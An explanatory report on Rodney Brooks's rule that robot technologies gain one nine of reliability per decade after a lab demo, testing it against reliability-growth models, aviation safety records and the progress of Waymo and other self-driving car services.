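# Rodney Brooks's rule that robots gain one nine of reliability per decade

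## What the rule says and what Brooks bases it on

Rodney Brooks's rule of one nine per decade is a rule of thumb about how long robots take to become reliable. Brooks holds that a robot technology needs ten or more years after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for every further tenfold cut in its failures. Engineers call each tenfold cut a "nine", after the digits in 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. People mainly use the rule to argue against forecasts that self-driving cars, humanoid robots and AI agents will soon be in wide use. It is one experienced practitioner's generalisation, and Brooks calls it a law only in homage to the science fiction of his boyhood.

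Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then its successor until 2007, according to his MIT CSAIL biography, *Rodney Brooks*. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, in 1990, and later co-founded Rethink Robotics, which sold factory robots until it closed in 2018. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which builds mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

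### The wording

Brooks set out the rule in a blog essay, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, which the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2024) dates to the end of July 2024. The rule is the third law. Under the first two, a robot must not look more capable than it is, and it must not take away the agency of the people around it, especially when it is failing.

Brooks's third law says that a robot technology needs "10+ years of steady improvement" after a lab demo of the job it is meant to do. In that time it has to become cheap, and its makers have to learn its limitations so thoroughly that it can "deliver 99.9% of the time". After that, he writes, "Every 10 more years gets another 9 in reliability."

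Each condition narrows the claim. Brooks counts the years separately for each target task, so a robot's ten years of folding shirts in a laboratory do not count toward making beds. A lab demo here means a demonstration that a technique can work, with its makers present to help it succeed. Brooks includes low cost because he is writing about robots that people buy and expect to earn back their price. That condition also makes the rule harder to refute, since a machine that reached 99.9% early at enormous expense would not count against it.

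A limitation is known when the makers understand where the robot fails, so they can keep it out of those places or tell the customer. A Roomba cannot climb stairs, for example, but buyers don't count that as a breakdown. The natural reading is therefore that the 99.9% applies within those known limits. The "10+" means that ten years is a minimum.

### Counting nines

If f is the failure rate, meaning the share of attempts, miles or hours that end in failure, the number of nines is

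n = −log₁₀(f).

Reliability is the remaining share, 1 − f. One failure in a thousand gives three nines. The number need not be whole: 99.5% reliability is about 2.3 nines. Taking Brooks's minimum of ten years as the actual time, the rule gives this schedule:

| Years beyond the lab demo | Reliability | Nines | A robot doing 100 tasks a day fails about once every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3 | 10 days |
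| 20 | 99.99% | 4 | 100 days |
| 30 | 99.999% | 5 | 1,000 days |

Brooks gives reliability figures only at ten-year intervals. If progress between them is even, the failure rate t years after the demo is 10 to the power −(2 + t/10), from year ten onward. It falls by about 21% a year and halves about every three years. At year zero, the formula would give a demo that already works 99% of the time, which nothing in Brooks's wording supports. A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine and must gain two more in its first decade to fit the rule, so progress may well be faster in the early years than later.

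The number of nines also depends on the unit. A car that fails once per million miles has six nines of reliability per mile but five per ten-mile ride. At one nine per decade, that difference equals ten years of progress. Brooks's phrase "of the time" doesn't specify the unit, but his explanation describes a robot trying a task, which suggests counting attempts.

The rule also needs a definition of failure. Brooks's is strict: if a customer ever feels the need to press a robot's emergency stop button, the people who built and sold the robot have failed. A robot could have three nines for finishing its job without help and six nines for not injuring anyone, and someone quoting the rule could pick either figure.

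### Brooks's reasons

Brooks's case starts with demonstrations, which show that a robot can succeed but leave its failure rate almost unknown. In the laboratory, he writes, graduate students do everything in their power to "nurse the robot through the demonstration". Viewers of the resulting video do not learn how many takes it needed, and some videos show robots under remote control or sped up to many times their real speed. A robot that succeeds once in three tries can produce the same clip as one that fails once in a thousand.

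Brooks imagines a customer's robot on its 8,354th attempt at the same job, with no students or anyone else nearby who wants it to succeed. He thinks the customer must be able to assume that it will. That standard is stricter than 99.9% reliability. If attempts are independent, a robot with three nines has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of completing 8,354 of them without a failure. With four nines the chance is 43%, and with five it is 92%. In his scorecard of 1 January 2025, part of an annual review of dated predictions he made in 2018, Brooks (2025) likewise concludes that real work takes "four, five, or six nines". His schedule puts those levels 20, 30 and 40 years after the demo.

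Brooks argues that later attempts at a task can be harder for a robot than the first because the conditions are not really the same. A program mostly deals with an abstract machine that carries out its instructions consistently, whereas a robot depends on forces, the exact positions of objects, and people, who vary a great deal. Small differences add up to situations that no one tried in the laboratory. Engineers have to encounter each such failure before they can change the product to prevent it from recurring. For a single robot doing 100 tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks turns up in about ten days, while one that occurs once in 100,000 takes nearly three years. In *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks gives much the same reason for expecting AI systems to need decades of fixes.

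This mechanism is plausible, and Brooks has had unusual opportunities to observe it. He recalls in *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots* that iRobot's first manufacturing run of Roombas was 70,000 machines, and that the company later made millions a year. By 2015 it had sold more than 12 million home robots and deployed more than 5,000 for defence and security, according to *The Pransky interview* (Pransky, 2015). In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) puts the number of iRobot's cleaning robots in homes at 55 million.

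His other companies worked at a smaller scale and on harder jobs. Rethink delivered thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had humanlike upper bodies, to factories between 2012 and 2018. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that one Sawyer in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours when its owners shut it down in late 2025. Robust.AI has deployed its hundredth Carter, a self-driving cart, according to Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*. Brooks told Heater that a company has not really deployed anything until customers call at three on a Sunday morning to ask what is going on. Robust.AI had received one such call. The company has no remote operators to help its carts, so they have to handle problems on their own or with help from whoever is nearby.

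Brooks's experience is good evidence of what customers demand but weaker evidence of how fast reliability improves. The 35,236 hours are total running time, which gives no reliability figure without a count of the failures. In his slides for a talk of 17 September 2025, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks lists four families of his major commercial robots by the number of digits in their sales: one has eight digits, one has five and two have four. The record is therefore lopsided, with at least 98% of the machines in a single family. People controlled iRobot's military PackBot remotely, so its service at the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 tested the ruggedness of its hardware more than its ability to act alone.

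The same slides repeat the third law word for word and come closer than the essay to showing the pattern behind it. Brooks lists eight capabilities that he considers ready for use in products, most with a rough date. Planning a path across a flat map matured 20 years ago. Physical interaction with people came within roughly the last 15 years. Navigating around moving obstacles, managing whole fleets and labelling objects in images came within about the last ten, and tracking people's body movements within about the last five. Building maps from camera images has been fully mature for only the last three years. The eighth is wheeled movement, where the recent gain is in moving freely in any direction.

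Brooks's second list covers capabilities that are still "coming along", and he grades them by whether they need engineering, innovation or invention. They include picking stacked boxes, two-legged walking that is safe near people, and hands with a tenth of human dexterity. The two lists fit his claim that working products consist mostly of old technology. But neither list includes starting dates or failure rates, so nobody can use them to work out how long any of the eight took to gain a nine.

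### What the evidence leaves open

Brooks's essay contains no dataset. He supports the first half of the rule with one sentence, recalling that he has "rarely seen" a deployed robot use a technology less than ten years past its lab demo. This describes the age of the parts in finished robots, not their reliability, and the figure of 99.9% has no separate source. The pattern could also reflect caution by companies that prefer proven parts because they must support what they sell. That caution would produce the same ten-year lag even if some newer methods would have worked.

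Brooks also doesn't define when the count of decades starts. His one fully worked case shows how much the starting point matters. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recounts presenting a paper in March 1985 on how a mobile robot could build a map from what it sees. Its central idea was that a robot that recognises a place it has visited before can correct its estimates of everywhere it has been in between. Brooks had run no experiments, but Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, who presented the same idea at the same conference, had done so using sonar. A 1986 paper by Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman fixed the geometry, hundreds of people spent the next 20 years working to make the method practical, and early this century a version using laser rangefinders more or less worked. The camera version became practical at large scale only recently, some 40 years after the first paper.

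It took 20 years or 40, depending on whether the laser version counts as the same technology and whether a paper without experiments counts as the start. Brooks credits cheap graphics processors, made for deep learning, with finally making camera maps practical. This also fits the rule poorly, because the processors came from another industry, and steady improvement of the robots would not have produced them on any particular timetable.

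The time image labelling took to mature also depends on the starting date. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says deep neural networks took over the field in 2012, and in his slides he described the capability as mature by 2025. That is at most 13 years from 2012, but more than 30 from the convolutional networks that Kunihiko Fukushima described in 1979.

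The August essay makes the starting point even less certain. In it, Brooks allows new research ideas ten to twenty years to reach "really solid lab demonstrations", and a month earlier he had described a solid demonstration as one that works again and again. The demos in the 2024 essay don't meet that standard, because students have to nurse the robot along. Counting from the first shaky success rather than the first solid one could move the starting point by two decades, which is two nines under the rule.

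The second half of the rule, that each further nine takes ten years, has the least support. The essay says only that removing the remaining failures takes "many more years", which could mean five years per nine or twenty, and the interval could lengthen as failures get rarer. A steady nine per decade is an exponential curve, and Brooks himself lists "exponentialism" among the sins of technology forecasting, meaning the habit of assuming, without good grounds, that a process will improve at a regular rate as computer chips did. His rule describes a much slower curve, but it also assumes a regular rate and so needs the same kind of grounds.

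Brooks tracks his forecasts over the years in scorecards. In the January 2025 scorecard, he quotes the rule in full in a passage on humanoid robots and adds that current lab demos are shakier than the ones he had in mind when he wrote it. The January 2026 scorecard and the July 2026 review do not state the rule. Both share its reasoning, especially about the distance between a demonstration and a product, but neither gives a number of years per nine.

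The predictions under review also date from 2018, six years before Brooks published the rule. In *3 Laws of Robotics*, a short version on Robust.AI's website, he says the laws had guided him implicitly before he wrote them down. His 2018 dates only partly fit that claim. He labels many of them NET ("no earlier than"), meaning the first year in which he thinks an event could happen. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, he gave 2026 for a lab demo, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. The nine years from demo to affordable product are close to the rule's ten. For a robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door, he gave 2025 for the demo and 2028 for deployment, a gap of only three years. In July 2026 Brooks judged that nobody had plausibly demonstrated either robot, so the rule's ten years have not started for either task.

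## Whether years, effort or operating experience sets the pace

Brooks measures the wait in years, but he attributes it to the work of finding and fixing failures. A company might do that work faster by hiring more engineers, or by running more robots so that failures appear sooner. If either works, a decade per nine describes how robot companies have usually operated, and a company that operated differently could gain a nine in less time.

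### Counting work

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, measures progress in work instead of years. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that improving reliability is a "march of nines" and that "Every single nine is the same amount of work." The first nine gets a team to a working demo, and the second through fifth each take as much work as the first.

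Karpathy also gave a rough pace for Tesla, saying that in about five years there "we went through maybe three nines or two nines". That is four to six nines per decade against Brooks's one. The comparison is weak because Karpathy said he didn't know the exact number, gave no unit and didn't say which nines they were. Which nines they were matters because Brooks's rule sets no steady pace below 99.9%. If Tesla's software went from 90% to 99.9%, it made in five years a gain that Brooks would expect to take no longer than the period after a demo, which he puts at ten years or more. Karpathy's team would then have been about twice as fast as the rule, or somewhat more, rather than four to six times as fast.

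Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it may not take the same amount of time. A team with a flat budget would spend the same time on each nine, as in Brooks's schedule, while a team that doubled its budget and spent it well would take half as long. The pace also depends on the kind of product. Karpathy agreed with Patel that software should spread faster than self-driving cars did, because "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

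In *The March of Nines*, a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes the idea that each nine takes as much work as the last as workplace folklore. He adds that some technologists think each nine can take ten times the time and money of the one before. Costs would then run 1, 10, 100, 1,000, with each step costing about nine times as much as all the earlier steps combined. An industry could still gain one nine per decade, but it would have to raise its spending by about 26% every year.

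Kelly argues that doing more of the same does not produce the next nine. Raising a service from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and new work habits, and people resist these changes because the existing system works so well.

Kelly says Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has spent about $25 billion over 16 years. He expects it to need at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can support 100,000 of its cars. On the tenfold view, the next nine alone would cost at least $225 billion. Kelly's forecast is closer to the equal-work view, but it also assumes that Waymo has about as many nines left to gain as it has already gained, and he doesn't give a count of either.

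Neither man offers data on what any particular nine required. Both accounts also leave out the time it takes for failures to show up, so a thousand engineers with a single robot would spend much of their time waiting for it to fail.

### Counting exposure

Reliability engineers have a standard model of that wait. In 1964 J. T. Duane used test records for equipment whose makers were fixing faults as they appeared, and plotted the average time between failures against total running time. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points tended to fall on a straight line. According to *Duane plots*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, many other engineers have since seen similar results.

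A straight line on such a graph means a power law. In the version that Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, SaRS, sets out, the failure rate is

f(T) = kT^(−a)

Here T is total exposure, k is a constant, and a is the growth slope, which measures how quickly reliability improves as exposure accumulates. To gain one nine, f must fall to a tenth of its present value. If that takes r times the exposure, then r^(−a) = 1/10, and so

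r = 10^(1/a)

With a slope of a = 0.5, gaining one nine takes 100 times the exposure. NIST puts the slope for virtually all reliability improvement tests between 0.3 and 0.6. One nine takes about 2,150 times the exposure at a slope of 0.3 and about 46 times at 0.6.

In one of NIST's worked examples, a test ran for 1,500 hours and recorded eight failures, the first at 33 hours and the last at 1,499. The growth slope was 0.437. If that slope held, adding the next nine would take 194 times the operating time, or about 290,000 hours. One machine running day and night would take 33 years to reach that total, but a hundred machines would take four months, provided the engineers could fix the faults fast enough.

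The number of years therefore depends on how fast exposure grows. If total exposure is multiplied by g each year, it reaches g^t times its starting value after t years. Setting that equal to 10^(1/a) gives the time for one nine:

t = 1 / (a log₁₀ g)

| Yearly growth in total exposure | Years per nine, a = 0.3 | Years per nine, a = 0.5 | Years per nine, a = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | 16.7 | 10 | 8.3 |
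| Doubling | 11.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 2 | 1.7 |

On this model, each nine takes a decade only if total exposure grows at a particular rate, which depends on a. With a = 0.5, that rate is 58% a year, which would multiply total exposure a millionfold over three decades. A young company that is expanding its fleet quickly should beat Brooks's schedule, while a fleet that has stopped growing should fall far behind it. With a = 0.5, a fleet of constant size that has run for five years would need another 495 years to gain its next nine.

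Effort still matters because it affects the slope. NIST associates a slope of 0.3 with a minimally effective programme, perhaps one with an inexperienced team or many poorly understood failure mechanisms, and 0.6 with one close to the best that engineers achieve. If exposure doubles every year, the better programme gains a nine in half the time.

The model has weaknesses as a guide to robots. It describes a pattern in industrial test data, often from tests lasting weeks, so applying it over several nines is a large extrapolation. Improvement can also stop. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, covers 14 sets of failure data. In nine of them, the failure rate fell quickly at first, then levelled off while still substantial. Four showed no reliability growth. The early improvement typically lasted for about six failures and had ended by a quarter or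 half of the way through the test. After that, more hours of the same testing would not have added nines.

Growth models also generally assume that only design fixes change between tests, as the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) points out. A fast-growing robot company violates that assumption because each new city or customer brings conditions its robots have not encountered. Its measured reliability may therefore stay flat or fall even as its robots accumulate operating experience.

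Data from California allow a small check of Brooks's rule for self-driving cars. Companies testing there must report disengagements, occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a trend to the monthly reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell about 14% a month at Pony AI and 7% a month at Cruise. At those rates, gaining a nine would take Pony AI about 1.3 years and Cruise about 2.7. Waymo's rate fell 2% a month, too little to distinguish from no change, and Zoox's stayed flat.

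The companies made very different gains over the same two years, which is hard to explain by calendar time alone. Differences in miles driven explain part of the pattern. Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles in the period and Pony AI about 190,000, and a newcomer can multiply a small total much faster than a leader can multiply a large one. But Zoox drove the least and didn't improve, although Pan and colleagues caution that it drove too little for a firm estimate.

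The result depends on the method of analysis as well. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) uses an earlier study as an illustration. That study followed individual vehicles and found that Waymo was improving too. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because they miss hazardous moments when nobody took over.

### The airline record

Two years is a short time to test a rule about decades, but commercial aviation has a record of more than half a century. In a 2024 paper, which MIT News summarises in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra measured deaths per passenger boarding worldwide. They found one death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

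That is a 39-fold fall, or 1.6 nines, over the roughly 47 years between the midpoints of the two periods. The rate is about a third of a nine per decade, or 30 years per nine. Barnett compares the trend with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips. The conversion to nines and the comparison with Brooks's rule are this report's.

Aviation's progress stayed fairly steady, at between 0.24 and 0.47 of a nine per decade, which supports Brooks by showing that an industry can keep improving exponentially for a very long time. But the pace was a third of what his rule would predict. Aviation had already reached 5.5 nines per boarding when the record began, far beyond any home robot, and later nines may take longer. Deaths per boarding also depend on pilots, air traffic control and how many people a crash kills, not just on machine failures. Barnett suggests that training and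 the work of safety agencies contributed to the improvement, alongside technology such as collision avoidance systems.

In 2018–2022 the death rate per boarding in the countries with the weakest safety records was 36.5 times the rate in the leading group, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. That gap is 1.6 nines, as much as the whole world gained in 47 years. Both groups had the same decades to improve, so the number of years cannot explain the gap.

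### Gaining nines without waiting for failures

Simulation is the most direct way to shorten the wait. Software can run for far more hours in simulation than a fleet can in the real world, and engineers can fill those hours with bad weather, faulty sensors and other rare conditions. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues describe, researchers injected errors into the parts of a simulated perception system that detect objects and work out the system's own position, instead of waiting for the errors to happen on the road. Errors in one part led to errors in others, and statistical models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results less well.

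However, simulated hours count as the same number of hours of real exposure only if the simulated robot fails in the same ways as the real one. A simulator mostly reproduces the kinds of trouble its makers thought to include, while Brooks's argument is about situations that no one tried. Pan and colleagues, writing about AI agents, warn that mechanisms found with simulated tasks and artificial faults need checking against field observations before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. The warning applies equally to robots. Physical laboratory tests have a similar problem. According to the National Academies report, early laboratory tests can give much longer times between failures than tests in other circumstances.

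Redundancy can add nines without making any single system more reliable. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and either can do the job alone, both fail together once in a million attempts, which raises reliability from three nines to six. But this holds only if their failures are independent. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as glare that blinds two cameras at once, the pair fails about once in 10,000 attempts, and the second system adds one nine instead of three.

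AI systems often fail from shared causes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong rate of joint failure. Using two different systems would help more, but they would cost more to build and maintain, and Brooks's third law requires low cost as well as reliability.

Formal proof can remove the need for operating experience. A developer proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a stated range, and a computer checks the proof. Within that range, the failure rate for that property is zero. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source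 software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The guarantees cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Other developers are already extending the approach. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, a processor family that is harder to model and much more widely used.

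However quickly a proof is produced, its main limit is that it covers only the model and the specification that people wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. "Does not crash" is a useful specification for a software library, but for a robot it covers only the program's interaction with a well-understood machine, which Brooks considers the lesser problem. A proof could establish that the code controlling a robot's arm never crashes, but to prove that the arm will pick up a wet glass without dropping it, someone would first have to describe the glass, the water and the gripper accurately enough to reason about them.

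## Self-driving cars as a test of the rule

Self-driving cars offer the fullest test of Brooks's rule so far. Researchers demonstrated them almost four decades ago, and companies have since driven them hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. In 2018 Brooks made dated predictions about their progress, which he has graded every year since.

### Choosing the starting date

In his August 2026 essay, Brooks traces self-driving cars from 1987 to the taxi service that Waymo runs today. In 1987 he attended a talk by Ernst Dickmanns, whose team had built a van that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007 the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles held by the US military's research agency, got people thinking that such cars could be practical. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Google car, a predecessor of Waymo's, onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office.

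Taking Brooks's ten years as exact, the rule gives these dates:

| Reliability | Counting from 1987 | Counting from 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 1997 | 2017 |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 2007 | 2027 |
| 99.999% (five nines) | 2017 | 2037 |
| 99.9999% (six nines) | 2027 | 2047 |

The rule predicts 5.9 nines of reliability for 2026 counting from the earlier start, and 3.9 counting from the later one. If reliability is measured per mile, that is one failure every 790,000 miles or one every 7,900 miles.

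The count from 1987 fits badly. It puts the cars at four nines in 2007, when they were only starting to look practical, and above five nines by 2019. In May 2019 Brooks noted that Uber was far from its goal of having safety drivers, who sat in its test cars ready to take over, intervene only once every 13 miles. Meeting that goal would have meant 1.1 nines per mile.

Brooks could answer that Dickmanns demonstrated a different task. The van drove 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, and Brooks pointed out in his 2018 post that researchers had spent the next 30 years mostly on driving and very little on picking up or dealing with passengers. That is a fair reason to count from 2007 for city taxis. But it implies that freeway driving, with a 20-year head start, should have matured first. Waymo instead was carrying the public around San Francisco in 2024, began offering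 freeway rides there only around the end of 2025, and has since withdrawn from freeways twice.

The rule fits much better when counted from 2007. The first decade then ends in 2017, and late that year Waymo began sending cars with nobody inside onto public roads in Phoenix. However, Brooks published the rule in 2024, when anyone could see which starting date fitted. Counting from his own ride in 2012 would give 3.4 nines today, and the rule includes no way to choose among the three dates.

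### The forecasts

In March 2017 Brooks copied a list of predictions by car and technology executives from a website about driverless cars, and he has shown it in his talks and scorecards ever since. The list had Audi reaching full autonomy by 2017 and Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. In January 2026 Brooks counted 20 predictions, of which 18 had fallen due and none had come true, even late. His total has varied, from 21 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks 2021) to 23 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks 2022), but he counted no successes in either year.

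In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks also correctly predicted that there would be none, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee shared his doubts.

These results show that the industry was far too optimistic and Brooks was right to doubt it. They are weak evidence for a rate of one nine per decade, because anyone who disbelieved the executives would have predicted them just as well. The "even late" part also depends on whether a car that gets remote assistance counts as self-driving, which is the main dispute about Brooks's own forecasts.

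| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Date | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Brooks scored it correct in January 2022 |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Brooks scored it correct in July 2026, 18 months early |
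| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | In dispute |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Open |

The scorecards from 2022 on print the first date as 2021, which makes no difference to the score.

A NET prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every entry would have a perfect record today. Brooks raised a version of this problem in his 2022 scorecard, where he asked whether he deserved credit for his 2018 NET predictions about special freeway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves, since nobody was working on either. The 2032 prediction is better evidence of his judgment than the others, because it is the one that events came close to disproving.

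### Whether Waymo's service counts

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, which made it eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than counting it as a miss. People still assist the cars, he wrote, and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

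Within days, readers objected on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where sashank_1509 and benreesman (2025) both took Waymo's side. sashank_1509 accused Brooks of setting a standard so broad and ambiguous that Waymo could probably never meet it. The commenter wrote that even if the cars needed help only once in 1,000 miles, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive and object to 3.26 billion interventions a year. When the next scorecard came out, another Hacker News commenter called Brooks's method "rules lawyering".

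Brooks's earlier writing shows that part of this charge is wrong. His 2018 post doesn't mention remote assistance for cars, but Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, reprints his comment from a year earlier that driverless means no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In January 2021 he refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, because the cars had remote overseers. He also urged reporters to ask companies whether a remote person could even set a way-point for a stuck car. Waymo's staff now do something close to this, and Brooks raised the issue four years before the San Francisco service put his prediction at risk.

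Brooks has not been entirely consistent, though. In May 2019 he listed what it would take to call a Tesla an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, paying members of the public who choose the destination, and regular streets shared with human drivers. The list does not rule out remote assistance, and Waymo's San Francisco service appears to meet every item.

In July 2026 Brooks changed the standard again, this time to his own disadvantage, by accepting services with remote assistance for the 50-city prediction "since the world has changed out from under me". This made little difference, because Waymo planned to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He did not make the same change to the 2032 prediction, where it would have removed his main defence. He could still have reasonably objected that the cars don't stop wherever the rider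 wants, since the prediction specified arbitrary locations. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and the cars rarely dropped him right at his house. But anyone who applied the same standard to both predictions would have to call the 2032 one a near miss at best.

Brooks replies that he is holding companies to their promise that the cars would drive themselves. Waymo relies on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give the cars commands such as "ignore the lack of a green signal", and gig workers get about $20 a job through an app called Honk for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Waymo defended the phrase "fully autonomous" to the Arizona Daily Star.

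The wording of the rule favours Brooks here. In his 2024 essay, Brooks requires a deployed robot to manage without any help from its makers, and he complains that drivers blocked by a stuck car could only wait for a remote operator to notice it. By that definition, the rule applies to the car alone, and every request for help counts as a failure. A passenger who arrives on time would probably define reliability differently and not care whether a remote operator had helped the car.

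### How often the cars ask for help

Brooks wrote in January 2025 that remote staff reportedly send a car some input every one to two miles. A year later he wrote that he believed it was every few miles, but that the companies don't advertise the figure. The user sashank_1509 had heard from friends that it was more than 100 miles. A commenter on Hacker News cited a 2023 news report of one request about every five miles at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

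California's disengagement reports record how often cars left autonomous mode during test driving, which has little bearing on how much help a robotaxi needs. A car can request advice while staying in autonomous mode, and those requests aren't counted. According to the same thread, Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024 and Amazon's Zoox about 28,000.

The figures give very different numbers of nines for what is roughly the same technology:

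| What counts as a failure | Miles between failures | Nines per mile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote input to a Waymo, reports cited by Brooks | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Remote assistance to a Cruise car, 2023 | about 5 | 0.7 |
| Remote assistance to a Waymo, sashank_1509's hearsay | over 100 | over 2 |
| Disengagement of a Waymo, 2024 | about 10,000 | 4 |

At one nine per decade, the range from the top row to the bottom is about 40 years of progress.

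Staffing gives another way to estimate the rate. A Hacker News commenter cites an article reporting that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drive about 4 million miles a week. That is about 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant works. At an average of 25 miles an hour, each assistant covers about 14 moving cars, too many to drive by remote control.

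If the cars asked for help every two miles, each assistant would have to answer a request every 21 seconds around the clock, which is hard to believe unless most answers take a single click. Very rare requests are also hard to believe. To finish 99.9% of four-mile rides unaided, a car could ask for help only about once every 4,000 miles. Each assistant would then get one request every 12 hours, and Waymo would be unlikely to employ 70 people for so little work. If a typical request takes a minute and assistants are busy half the time, the cars ask for help about once every 11 miles. Both assumptions are guesses, but they would have to be very different to bring the figure anywhere near 4,000 miles.

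If reliability means finishing a ride without help, Waymo very probably has fewer than three nines 19 years after the Urban Challenge, while the rule predicts almost four. This is consistent with the rule only because Brooks's figure is "10+" years, which allows for a slow start.

In the January 2025 thread, a commenter called tsimionescu proposed settling the argument with sashank_1509 by looking at how often the cars need help. A car that needs help every mile or two is not really self-driving, tsimionescu argued, because someone probably has to watch it constantly. If it needs help only every 20 or 100 miles and requests it automatically, one person can look after dozens of cars, and in tsimionescu's view Brooks was wrong about whether the technology was viable. Brooks agrees that the intervention rate is the number to watch, because he expects it to determine whether the companies make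 money, but only the companies can supply it.

### Crashes

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is an advantage of about 0.7 of a nine, or about seven years of progress under the rule.

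Measured by injury crashes, Waymo is well ahead of Brooks's schedule. Counting from 2007, the rule implies one failure every 7,900 miles. If each failure were an injury crash, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would be in one every eight months. Ordinary drivers have far fewer injury crashes than that, and Waymo's rate is less than a fifth of theirs.

Brooks was more pessimistic in January 2025, when he wrote that real data did not support the promise of safer cars. His examples came from Cruise and an electric car maker's driving software, and he argued that the whole industry's 70 million miles were too few for broad conclusions. Waymo alone has since driven almost four times as many.

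Waymo's 270 million miles are too few, however, to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Brooks's scorecards give about 35,000 road deaths a year in the United States and almost 9 billion miles of driving a day. That is one death every 94 million miles, or eight nines of reliability per mile. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck. Counting from 2007, driverless cars would not reach eight nines under the rule until 2067.

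The 82% figure also doesn't measure the pace of improvement, because it averages old miles with new ones. At one nine per decade, Waymo's injury-crash rate would fall by 21% a year. The exposure model would predict a faster fall. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024 and was giving more than half a million a week by November 2026. If total exposure grew as quickly, a growth slope of 0.5 would cut the rate by about a third each year. Telling which prediction is closer would require a separate crash rate for each year, on similar roads.

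Waymo can have a good crash record but a weak record of completing trips without help, partly because its cars can stop when their software can't determine how to proceed. Stopping turns a possible crash into a delay, which a remote worker then resolves. Brooks described a case from November 2025, when a FedEx truck was unloading outside his house on a steep San Francisco street. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to get past a nine-foot load that stuck out beyond the truck. Brooks walked toward the car until it backed away, and it tried twice more before turning around, probably on instructions from a remote assistant. Nobody was hurt, so the episode would not appear in the injury statistics, although Brooks thought the car could have injured the FedEx driver.

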